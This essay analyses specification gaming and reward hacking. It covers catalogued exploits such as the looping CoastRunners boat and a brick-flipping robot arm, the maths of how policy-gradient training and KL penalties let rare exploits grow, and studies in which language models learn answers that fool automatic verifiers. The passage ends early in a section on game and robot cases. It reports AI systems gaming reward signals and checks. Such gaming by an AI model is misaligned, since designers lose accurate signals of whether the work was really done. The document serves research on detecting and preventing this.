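# How Far Specification-Gaming Exploits Lie from a Policy's Ordinary Behavior

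## The claim about extreme optima and the ways to measure an exploit's distance

Specification gaming is behavior that scores well on a stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for knocking over targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

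People usually notice how different the boat's circling is from racing. We can also ask how different it was from what the same agent had been doing a little earlier in training. If the boat had already been blundering into the lagoon and hitting a target now and then, training only had to make an existing behavior more common. If it had never done anything like circling, training somehow produced a new kind of behavior, and we would want to know how.

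A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities using internal numbers called parameters. Designers can seldom compute what they want (the true objective), so they train on a proxy reward, a score that they can compute and that normally correlates with it, as when game points stood in for winning the race. In reinforcement learning, the training program lets the policy act, scores the results, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the better-scoring actions more probable, often repeating this millions of times. Artificial evolution works with populations instead: the program copies the better-scoring candidates with small random changes and discards the rest. Both methods start from what the current policies do, rather than surveying all possible policies and picking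 the best.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a hypothesis about that best policy, which he called edge instantiation. It holds that for most objectives people might write down or teach to a machine, the maximum lies at an edge of the space of solutions, where the solution is weirdly extreme by human standards and perhaps not an instance of the intended thing at all. His standard example comes from an exchange with Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving an AI the goal of making humans smile and teaching it to recognize smiles from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score counts smiles, the best plan makes each face as small as possible, so that the available matter yields the most faces. Stuart Russell has made the more general observation that an optimizer that maximizes some aspects of a solution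 tends to set the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

Yudkowsky also expected the problem to persist after designers patched the objective. For example, an agent that earns more for putting more water in a cauldron floods the workplace. If the designers change the objective so that four buckets earn full marks and extra water earns nothing, the agent can still raise the probability of four buckets from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, so an extreme plan still has the highest expected score.

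All of this concerns where a maximum lies. Yudkowsky stated the hypothesis for advanced agents, which search a larger space of solutions than people can, and he thought the problem much less severe for weaker ones. The claim that training will bring a policy to the maximum needs separate evidence, because a maximum can stay out of reach if no sequence of rewarded adjustments leads to it from where training begins. The published catalogues of specification gaming are the obvious place to look for that evidence.

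### What the catalogues record

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published the best-known list with her post *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), merging several older collections into a public spreadsheet. It held 30 examples in April 2018. Two years later, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues put the number at around 60 in *Specification gaming* (2020), and a copy of the spreadsheet whose newest case dates from 2021 has 62. Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* saved a copy of Krakovna's post in March 2026 that still includes a request for missing cases.

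Anyone can submit an example through a web form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits. She calls specification gaming "a somewhat vague category" and accepts only clear hacks, not merely suboptimal solutions. Each row gives a title, a short description, the people who ran the experiment, the original source and the name of whoever supplied the case, often with a video. No column records what the agent did earlier, how long it had trained when the exploit appeared, or what it tried before finding it.

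Krakovna's rule excludes much odd behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, the robotics researcher Irpan (2018) called reward hacking (the usual name for specification gaming when the objective is a reward signal) the exception. In his experience, a policy much more often gets stuck in a poor local optimum, a behavior that no small change improves even though better ones exist. His favorite example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for forward velocity and that in one run learned to travel on its back. This looks as silly as the boat's behavior, but Krakovna's list would include only the boat, because it scored higher than anyone could by completing the course normally, while the robot had just failed to learn to run. The list also depends on what people find striking enough to submit, which matters for any proportion computed from it.

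*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, circuits and simulated creatures. Lehman, Clune and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to these researchers' mailing lists, received 90 submissions, chose 32 anecdotes and made the contributors co-authors. The paper describes the accounts as fact-checked. All of them involve surprise, but only two of the paper's four categories contain exploits. In one, the fitness function (the score by which evolution selects) failed to express what the experimenter wanted. In the other, evolving programs took advantage of bugs in a simulator or in hardware. The remaining categories contain solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and solutions that resemble ones found in nature.

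Because an anecdote runs to a paragraph or more, it usually includes what the experimenter hoped for, what resulted, and how they closed the loophole. Some also hint at timing. One experimenter expected a hard problem to take many generations but got suspiciously near-perfect scores almost at once. An anecdote like this gives more detail than a spreadsheet row, but much less than a log of the run would. The two collections also overlap. Of the 62 spreadsheet entries, 14 cite Lehman and colleagues, so adding the totals would count those cases twice.

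Neither includes much about language models. A newer collection, *RH-Detect* (2026), gathers material on them from eleven existing datasets and sorts it into six categories, including padding an answer to please a grader, hard-coding expected test results, and replacing the checking function with one that always passes. It is meant for testing programs that detect reward hacking, not for studying how a model came to the behavior.

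### Two places to measure from

"Ordinary behavior" can mean the behavior of the starting policy, which is the policy before the training run in question, or of the intended policy, a competent policy that does the task as the designers meant. Writers on specification gaming mostly have the intended policy in mind. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution "quite different from the intended solution" where a poorer algorithm would not. Yudkowsky's weird extremes are similarly weird compared with what a designer imagines. But training begins from the starting policy, and the intended policy influences training only through the proxy.

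The same exploit can be far from the intended policy but close to an untrained one. In a Lego-stacking experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a robot arm had to place a red block on a blue one, and it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face whenever it was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block over. This is far from the intended policy because it involves no grasping, lifting or stacking. It is probably close to what an untrained arm does, since an arm flailing among blocks will knock one over long before it happens to stack one on another.

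In a contrasting case on Krakovna's list, Go-Explore, an algorithm for Atari games that are hard to explore, reached the treasure room at the end of a level in Montezuma's Revenge. A specific sequence of actions there triggers a bug that keeps the agent in the room, where it can collect points without limit. A competent player trying to finish the level would differ from this agent only at the end. A policy that presses buttons at random would almost never reach the room.

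When the starting policy is already good at the task, the two reference points are nearly the same, so the choice between them matters less. An example is a language model that answers most questions properly before reinforcement learning begins.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a single reference point, the base policy. This policy represents the behavior designers had in mind when they chose the proxy, and by definition proxy reward and true reward are positively correlated over the situations it visits. For a chatbot, the base policy is a starting policy, the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning begins. For a few autonomous cars among human drivers, it is a model of ordinary human driving, which is closer to a competent policy. Distance from the base policy therefore means somewhat different things in different experiments.

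Distance from the starting policy often does not separate exploits from intended improvements. In many of the gridworld tests in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), no penalty for drifting from a safe starting policy could rank the intended improvement above both the hack and no change.

### What there is to measure

The plainest measure is the starting probability, p, which is how often the starting policy produces the exploit when someone samples from it. On average it takes 1/p samples to see the exploit once. The chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

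1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, this probability is about 63 percent when n equals 1/p and 95 percent when n equals 3/p. A training run that draws ten thousand samples from the starting policy will almost certainly produce a one-in-a-thousand exploit, but almost certainly not a one-in-a-trillion exploit.

For language models, researchers can measure p directly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies models that learn to fool an automatic judge of mathematics answers. Before training, the experimenters drew 16 answers from each starting policy on each of 250 problems per pool. These 4,000 samples limit how rare a detectable exploit can be. The experimenters' smoothing adds half a hit and half a miss to the counts, so an exploit that never appears gets an estimate of about 1 in 8,000, whether its real frequency is 1 in 20,000 or zero.

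The value of p also depends on how finely one describes the behavior. "Leaves the course" and "circles in this lagoon in time with these three targets" are both true of the boat, but an untrained boat will do the first far more often than the second. Frequency alone is not enough, because training does not favor a common behavior that earns no reward. Exposure accounts for both frequency and reward. It is the expected number of rewarded samples of an exploit per training step, which equals samples per step times p times the share of the exploit's samples that the scorer accepts. This share also depends on how finely one describes the behavior. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for the family of similar strings.

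KL divergence compares entire distributions of behavior. If the old and the new policy each give a probability to every possible output x, then

KL(new, old) = sum over x of new(x) × ln( new(x) / old(x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on outputs that the old policy considered unlikely. When a policy acts many times in a row, the divergence of the whole run is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations the new policy encounters.

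The exploit's probability p under the starting policy determines exactly how far the policy must move to produce the exploit every time. If we keep only the starting policy's samples that show the exploit, each remaining output becomes more probable by a factor of 1/p. The logarithm in the formula then equals ln(1/p) for every output, so the new policy lies ln(1/p) nats from the old one. No other policy that always produces the exploit lies closer. The distance is therefore at least 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand exploit and at least 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million exploit.

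Actions are one thing and the situations they lead to are another. The occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions that a policy visits over time, with later moments counting for less. Laidlaw and colleagues define it, in plain notation, as

occupancy(s, a) = (1 − g) × expected sum over t of g^t × [1 if the policy is in situation s and takes action a at time t, otherwise 0]

where g, the discount factor, is at least 0 and below 1. The normalized return of a policy, written J, is then the sum of occupancy(s, a) × reward(s, a) over all situations and actions. It follows that two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under any reward of this form, and that any difference in return must come with a difference in occupancy.

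Laidlaw and colleagues favor measuring that difference with the chi-squared divergence. This is the ratio of new occupancy to old occupancy, averaged over what the new policy visits, minus 1. Its advantage is that it reacts strongly when rare situations become common. If the new policy visits a situation a thousand times as often as the old one did, the ratio enters the chi-squared average as 1,000, while KL divergence uses its logarithm, about 6.9.

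Their clearest example is a simulator in which the policy doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The optimized policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. The two policies are therefore close in their actions but far apart in their occupancy measures. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the two distances are the same, because no later situation depends on the answer.

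How bad the exploit is can be measured separately, as the loss on the true objective:

loss = J(reference policy, true reward) − J(new policy, true reward)

Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a correlated proxy has a positive loss against the base policy. This criterion is clear, but its result depends on which base policy is chosen. The circling boat has lost the whole race compared with a competent racer, but it may have lost nothing compared with an untrained boat, which presumably would not have finished either. The loss also doesn't have to grow with the other distances, because a tiny change of policy can ruin the outcome and a huge one can achieve exactly what the designers wanted.

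These numbers don't show how training could get from one policy to the other. That depends on whether the proxy reward rises with each small change along the way, or falls or stays flat before it rises. Irpan suggests a path where the reward keeps rising for his upside-down robot. Falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy came to do it consistently. A single burst of force then produced a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once the robot was reliably landing on its back, learning to push itself along in that position was easier than learning to get up and run. Each stage was rewarded, and the final behavior was far from standing still. This is Irpan's best guess, though, and such guesses are easy to make after the fact. Copies of the policy saved at successive points in training would be much better evidence.

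### A walker who leans to the right

A toy example shows how these measures can disagree. A walker takes 100 steps, each one place to the left or to the right. At first both directions are equally likely. Training then shifts the chance of going right from 0.5 to 0.6. The divergence at a single step is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats

and the whole run of 100 steps costs 2.0 nats. Someone who watched only a few steps could hardly tell the two walkers apart. But the mean end point has moved from 0 to 100 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 20 places to the right, and since the end points of the original walk have a standard deviation of 10 places (the square root of 100), the average walk now finishes two standard deviations out.

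The original walker ends 20 or more places to the right in 2.8 percent of its walks, and the new one does so in 54 percent. If there is a cliff 30 places to the right and only the walker's final position determines whether it falls, the original walker falls in about 0.18 percent of walks and the new one in 18 percent. Small changes in action can therefore make a large change in outcome, and the proportional change is greatest for outcomes that used to be rare.

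The length of the walk matters as well. If the chance of going right is 0.5 + d, where d is a small lean, each step adds roughly 2 × d² nats of divergence, and over n steps the mean end point moves by 2 × d × √n standard deviations. With the same lean of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the divergence is still only 0.020 nats per step, but the mean end point moves by 20 standard deviations. A small divergence per step therefore doesn't guarantee a small shift in the outcome, which also depends on the number of steps.

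If the walker instead goes right on all 100 steps, the divergence is 69 nats. The starting policy does this with probability (1/2)^100, less than once in 10^30 walks, so sampling alone would not find it. Whether training can reach this behavior depends on the reward. If the walker gets a point for every place it ends up to the right of its start, each small increase in the chance of going right raises the expected reward, and training can move that chance from 0.5 to 0.6 and on toward 1 without a lucky sample. If it gets a single point for 100 rights in a row and nothing otherwise, every early sample scores zero and training has nothing to strengthen. The final behavior is the same under both rewards, as are its starting probability, KL divergence and occupancy measure, so the difference lies in whether training gets a useful reward signal along the way.

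### Four labels for the cases

For this reason, the labels for individual cases are based on both the path and the distance. The starting policy is the reference point unless otherwise labeled.

- Near: the reference policy already produces the exploit at times, or reaches it by one small rewarded change. "At times" means often enough for the samples drawn in training to include it. The walker who ends 20 places to the right is near.
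- Chained: the exploit is far from the reference policy, but a series of steps joins the two and each step raises the proxy reward. Always going right is chained when every place earns a point.
- Isolated: training can reach the exploit only by crossing behavior with lower proxy reward, or by a lucky jump. Always going right is isolated when only the perfect walk earns anything.
- Cannot be told from the published record.

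Each label requires different evidence. A count of how often an exploit appears in samples from before training can establish that it was near. An experimenter's remark that it showed up immediately is weaker evidence of this. A chain requires some record of the intermediate behaviors and their scores. Isolation is the hardest to show, because somebody must have checked that the routes from the starting policy lead through worse or unchanged scores. An experimenter's surprise does not establish isolation, because it reflects how far the result lay from what the experimenter expected, and that expectation usually concerned the intended policy.

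The boat in the lagoon gets the last label if we rely only on OpenAI's account, which describes the agent's final circling and gives its score but does not report what the agent had been doing before it found the lagoon.

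## Why gradient training reaches some exploits and not others

The walker's two reward schemes differed in whether training got a useful signal before the final behavior occurred. We can see what makes a signal useful by following a single update of a policy-gradient method, the type of algorithm used for most reinforcement learning on language models.

The training program samples outputs from the current policy and scores them. It then computes each output's advantage, which is its score minus the batch's average score, and adjusts the parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model answers a math question eight times. One answer fools the automatic checker and scores 1, while the other seven are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.125, so the update raises the probability of the answer that fooled the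 checker with a weight of 0.875 and lowers the probability of each of the others with a weight of 0.125.

If none of the eight answers fools the checker, they all score 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy doesn't change. The score a fooling answer would have received has no effect, because no such answer was sampled. An exact maximizer, as described in edge instantiation, would return the highest-scoring output whether that output's starting probability was one in ten or one in ten trillion.

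Sampling explains only part of the difference, because a rare exploit's probability would grow slowly even if the program could average an update over all possible outputs.

### How long a rare exploit takes to grow

Take a policy with only two options, an exploit and the ordinary behavior, and let the exploit score D more. Write p0 for the exploit's starting probability and p for its current one. Most neural policies compute probabilities with the softmax function, which gives each option a number called a logit and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that number. With logits u for the exploit and v for the ordinary behavior,

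p = e^u / (e^u + e^v)

expected score = ordinary score + D × p

A small increase in u raises p by p × (1 − p) times that increase, and a small increase in v lowers p by the same amount. The gradient of the expected score is therefore D × p × (1 − p) for u and the negative of that for v. Gradient ascent moves each logit at a speed equal to its gradient, so the gap between them widens at 2 × D × p × (1 − p). Since p itself changes by p × (1 − p) per unit of gap, we get

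rate of change of p = 2 × D × p² × (1 − p)²

The square is what makes rare exploits so slow. A rare exploit contributes little to the expected score, so the logits hardly move, and its probability also responds weakly when they do. While p is small we can ignore the last factor, and the solution is 1/p0 − 1/p = 2 × D × t. The exploit takes over after a time of about

1 / (2 × D × p0)

For D = 1, this is 50 time units from a starting probability of 0.01 and 5,000 from 0.0001. The full equation gives 54 and 5,009 units to reach a probability of one half. One time unit is a series of updates whose step sizes add up to 1, such as a hundred updates with a step size of 0.01.

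The exploit stays very rare for most of that time. An exploit that starts at a probability of 0.0001 takes half of its 5,000 time units to reach 0.0002. It reaches 0.01 after about 4,955 units and then takes over in the next 54. An experimenter who notices only behaviors above one percent would conclude that it appeared suddenly, although its probability had been rising smoothly since the first update. Onset times measured in language models can test how well this account fits real training.

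When there are several options, a rare exploit also competes with the others. Each option's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its score and the current average score, so the logit of a common, fairly good option can rise faster than that of a rare, excellent one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options, one of which starts with 94 percent of the probability. If the best option starts at 5 percent and the remaining one at 1 percent, training approaches the best policy within about 100 updates. If those two starting values are swapped, the best option's probability falls at first. The highest-scoring exploit can therefore lose probability for a while to a modest improvement that the policy already produces more often.

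In this simple setting, training can eventually reach any option with a positive starting probability. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that even sample-based updates converge to the best option, with an expected shortfall that shrinks as 1/t. But it also constructs cases where the policy stays on a poor plateau for a time inversely proportional to the best option's starting probability. The guarantee therefore has little practical value for an exploit that starts at one in a trillion.

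The arithmetic changes with the way training measures the size of a step. The natural gradient measures it by how much the policy's probabilities change, where ordinary gradient ascent uses how much the logits change. This removes one of the small factors:

rate of change of p = D × p × (1 − p)

Under the natural gradient, the takeover time is about ln(1/p0) / D. For D = 1, that is 4.6 units from a starting probability of 0.01 and 9.2 units from 0.0001. This hundredfold drop in starting probability only doubles the time, whereas under the ordinary gradient it multiplies the time by a hundred. Neither formula should fit a real run exactly, because training programs often use optimizers such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients.

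Whichever gradient is used, training also has to draw about 1/p0 samples before the first example of the exploit appears. At 1,000 samples per update, a one-in-a-million exploit takes about 1,000 updates to appear once. Until then, its exposure is only 0.001 rewarded samples per update, even if the scorer always accepts it. The natural gradient's short takeover time matters only after the exploit has been sampled and rewarded.

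### What a penalty for moving away allows

Many designers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, partly to prevent reward hacking. The objective is then

expected reward − b × KL(new, old)

where b sets the strength of the penalty. We can find the best policy under this objective exactly. Define a target policy

target(x) = old(x) × exp( reward(x) / b ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

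ln( new(x) / old(x) ) = ln( new(x) / target(x) ) + reward(x) / b − ln Z

If we average this over the new policy's outputs and put it into the objective, the reward cancels and leaves

b × ln Z − b × KL(new, target)

The first term does not depend on the new policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the new policy equals the target. So the best policy is the target, which multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward / b) and renormalizes.

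With two options, the penalized optimum multiplies the exploit's starting odds by exp(D / b). The exploit gets more than half the probability when D / b exceeds about ln(1/p0), which is 9.2 for a one-in-ten-thousand exploit and 20.7 for one in a billion. This threshold also follows from the distance of ln(1/p0) nats calculated earlier, because moving that far increases the penalized reward when the extra reward D is larger than b times the distance. For D = 1 and b = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, so an exploit that starts at one in ten thousand ends up at 69 percent, while one that starts at one in a billion reaches only about one in 45,000.

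Because the threshold grows with the logarithm of an exploit's rarity, a modest reduction in the penalty coefficient b lets in much rarer exploits. Designers often choose a very small b. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a coefficient of 0.001 with rewards of 0 or 1. If we treat this as a penalty on whole answers, D / b is 1,000, and the optimum would favor a rewarded exploit with any starting probability above roughly 10^−434. A penalty this weak excludes practically nothing at the optimum, so if training doesn't reach a very rare exploit, it must be because training never finds it. If the proxy's errors have heavy tails, so that a few outputs score extremely high, even a strong penalty may not exclude exploits.

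### Behaviors that share parameters

So far each option has had its own logit. A neural network computes all of its probabilities from the same parameters, so an update that makes one output more probable also changes others. For a small update on a sampled output y, the change in the log-probability of another output x is approximately

step size × advantage of y × overlap of x and y

The overlap is the inner product of two directions in parameter space, the one that raises the log-probability of x fastest and the one that raises the log-probability of y fastest. When the overlap is positive, rewarding y makes x more probable, even if no one has ever sampled x.

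The walker who earns a point for every place to the right is a simple example. Every step has the same chance of going right, so rewarding a walk with 60 steps to the right also raises the probability of the perfect walk, in which all 100 steps go right. Raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the perfect walk about 80 million times more probable, though still too rare to sample in practice. At a chance of 0.95, it occurs about once in 170 walks, and the program starts to sample it. An exploit's probability under the starting policy can therefore be a poor guide to its probability halfway through training.

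*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the same argument to long chains of reasoning in language models. A model that gets each step right half of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate to 90 percent per step, the model succeeds in 12 percent of attempts. The paper concludes that practice on solvable problems makes previously inaccessible solutions reachable. An exploit that needs several steps could become reachable in the same way, provided that training rewards the individual steps for some other reason.

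Overlap can also make an exploit less likely before the policy has ever sampled it. If the exploit shares mechanisms with behavior that scores badly, each penalty for that behavior also lowers the exploit's probability.

### When hacks displace correct answers

An exploit often earns exactly the same reward as a correct answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the exploit becomes more common relative to correct answers. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. They divide answers into correct ones, rejected ones, and hacks, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The hacked share, q, is the proportion of accepted answers that are hacks.

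For each group there is a direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log-probability of that group as a whole. Call these directions h for hacks, c for correct answers and r for rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

(h − c) · (c − r) + q × |h − c|² > 0

where the dot is an inner product and the bars denote length. Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. This could happen if learning to produce a properly formatted final answer helped a model to bluff even more than it helped it to solve the problem. The term can also be negative, in which case learning to be correct works against hacking. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It reflects the fact that hacks supply part of the reward that drives training,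 and for given directions it grows with their share.

When each group has its own logit, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so hacks gain only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers, even though hacks and correct answers earn the same reward. Shared parameters can shift this threshold in either direction. In one simulation, the policy assigned probabilities through fixed shared features. When hacks started at a 30 percent share, they gained, and correctness rose for a while before it fell. When they started at 10 percent, reward and correctness both improved, and when they started at 50 percent, correctness fell throughout.

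The condition is exact only under strong assumptions. The analysis treats training as a gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient of the average reward, with no sampling noise, finite steps, adaptive optimizer, clipping or KL penalty. It also assumes that the verifier and the mix of questions stay fixed, that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and that all three groups have a positive probability. The condition applies only at the current policy, since the directions change during training. It describes how an exploit spreads once it has some probability, but it can't be used to determine whether a sampled run would have found the exploit, because the exact gradient includes every rare answer and a sample may not.

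To see whether the effect survives real updates, they trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check with a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The fine-tuning had deliberately placed the hack close to the model's ordinary behavior, and the experiment shows that a hack that starts out as common as correct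 answers can almost entirely replace them.

The reward could not have corrected this. Moya and colleagues prove that a training record of prompts, answers and verifier decisions looks the same whether the accepted answers are hacks or not. When they added a correction based on independent checks of a quarter of the accepted answers, the model reached 95.2 percent correctness.

### The dispute over the range of the starting model

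Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond what it could already do. They have mostly studied correct solutions to hard problems, but their measurements are also relevant to exploits, because the update reinforces a correct solution and an accepted exploit in the same way.

A softmax gives every possible output some positive probability, so training cannot produce an output that was strictly impossible before. The practical question is whether training makes outputs common that were previously too rare to appear in a realistic number of samples. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

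Yue and colleagues compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent with one attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions within the starting model's existing range.

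With so many attempts, a model could reach correct answers by lucky guesses, so they read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest solvable problems. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems. They also measured the probability the starting model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found that those answers were among the ones the starting model tends to produce. But that test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, which is weak support for their claim that all of the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the starting model.

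Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a related conclusion by measuring KL divergence. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used either reinforcement learning with a simple success reward and no KL penalty, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. At equal success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less of their other abilities. A model's divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot, with an R² (the share of variation that a fitted curve explains) of 0.96 in a toy image task and 0.71 in the language models. When they compared four training methods on the science questions, the two that learned from the model's own samples stayed closer to the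 starting model than the two that learned from outside answers, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers.

They explain this with a theorem. If rewards are 0 or 1 and certain regularity conditions hold, policy gradient converges to the policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence, among all available policies that always earn the reward. If the policy can represent any distribution, this closest policy keeps only the accepted outputs, in their original proportions, as in the earlier distance calculation, so hacks that made up one percent of accepted answers at the start would still make up one percent at the end. With one logit per group, the natural gradient does preserve these proportions, but Moya and colleagues' calculation shows that the ordinary gradient increases the more common group's share. The theorem is therefore better evidence that training tends toward nearby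 solutions in general than that it keeps exploits at their original share. The nearest solution can still be far away if every rewarded output started out very rare.

The main evidence on the other side is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL found sustained expansion on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, and plateaus on others. ProRL used a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference point to a more recent policy, so the penalty slowed the policy's movement without limiting the total distance it could move. By the formula above, training can multiply the odds of a rewarded output by up to exp(D / b) again after each reset. If D / b is 5, one fully optimized stage multiplies the odds by about 150, and three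 stages raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output above one half.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models with far more samples, up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles. The second ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved within the allowed attempts, but it no longer solved 175 that the starting model had. Many apparent gains turned out to be gains in reliability. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first ProRL model answered 96 percent of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, however, the first ProRL model kept its advantage up to the largest number of attempts.

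New successes do occur, though they are rarer than losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the losses hide the gains. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem cannot improve pass@256 and only narrows the range of answers. The researchers followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable early in ordinary training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable later.

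They also restricted updates to problems on which all eight sampled answers were wrong. Training then had no correct answers to reinforce and could only make the sampled errors less likely, yet pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. The probability removed from these errors shifted to other answers, including correct ones that the model had not sampled. The final method built on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, but that is a gain of only three problems out of 30.

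How much such gains mean depends on how rare the solutions were before. At 95 percent confidence, no success in 256 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 85, and no success in 8,192 attempts with a rate of up to about 1 in 2,700. Ordinary training draws enough samples to find many solutions at those rates, so a problem can count as unsolvable in the evaluation even though its solution is near, by the standard used here. Yue et al. and Chen et al. also evaluated their models with sampling settings that cut off the least probable continuations, so their counts can miss rare outputs that less restricted sampling during training would reach.

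Measurements inside the models suggest that training creates at least some new features rather than only amplifying existing ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no detectable role in reasoning in the first few checkpoints, but whose measured role then rose steadily to a clear positive value. This steady rise fits a chain of rewarded changes better than a sudden jump. However, the features may have made a small, undetected contribution from the start, and the two-option model predicts the same long period without apparent change.

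*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, describes an emerging consensus that the result of reinforcement learning depends on how close the starting model is to being able to do the task. Training sharpens what the model already does well and may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence. This suggests looking for exploits just beyond what the current policy produces and repeating the search as the policy changes. Pass@k can also hide an exploit because, as Wu and colleagues point out, even an occasional false acceptance by the verifier can make a problem count as solved when the model gets thousands of attempts.

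Both sides agree that training on text from outside the model can extend what it can solve. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, raised pass@k well above the starting model's at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems in two ways. On Minerva, supervised fine-tuning gained 28 problems and lost 18, while reinforcement learning gained 12 and lost 34. If the imitated text contains an exploit, fine-tuning can make the exploit more likely even if the model has never produced it, and later reinforcement learning then starts from that higher probability.

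## Exploits found by reinforcement learning in games and simulated bodies

Game-playing agents and simulated robots usually start with random parameters, so at first they move more or less at random, whereas a language model can already do a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. For older cases where nobody recorded an agent's early behavior, we can therefore still ask whether random movement would sometimes have earned the first reward on the way to the exploit.

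We also need to know how the exploit's score compared with those of other behaviors. Edge instantiation concerns the maximum of an objective, so even a very odd exploit is not an example of it if the exploit earned less proxy reward than the intended behavior.

### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack Lego bricks. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm made no progress, because random exploration almost never produced one. So they rewarded earlier stages too: 0.125 on each step with the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 with the brick at least 3 centimeters above the table, and 1 with the bricks stacked. In one version they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm got that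 reward by flipping the brick instead of stacking it.

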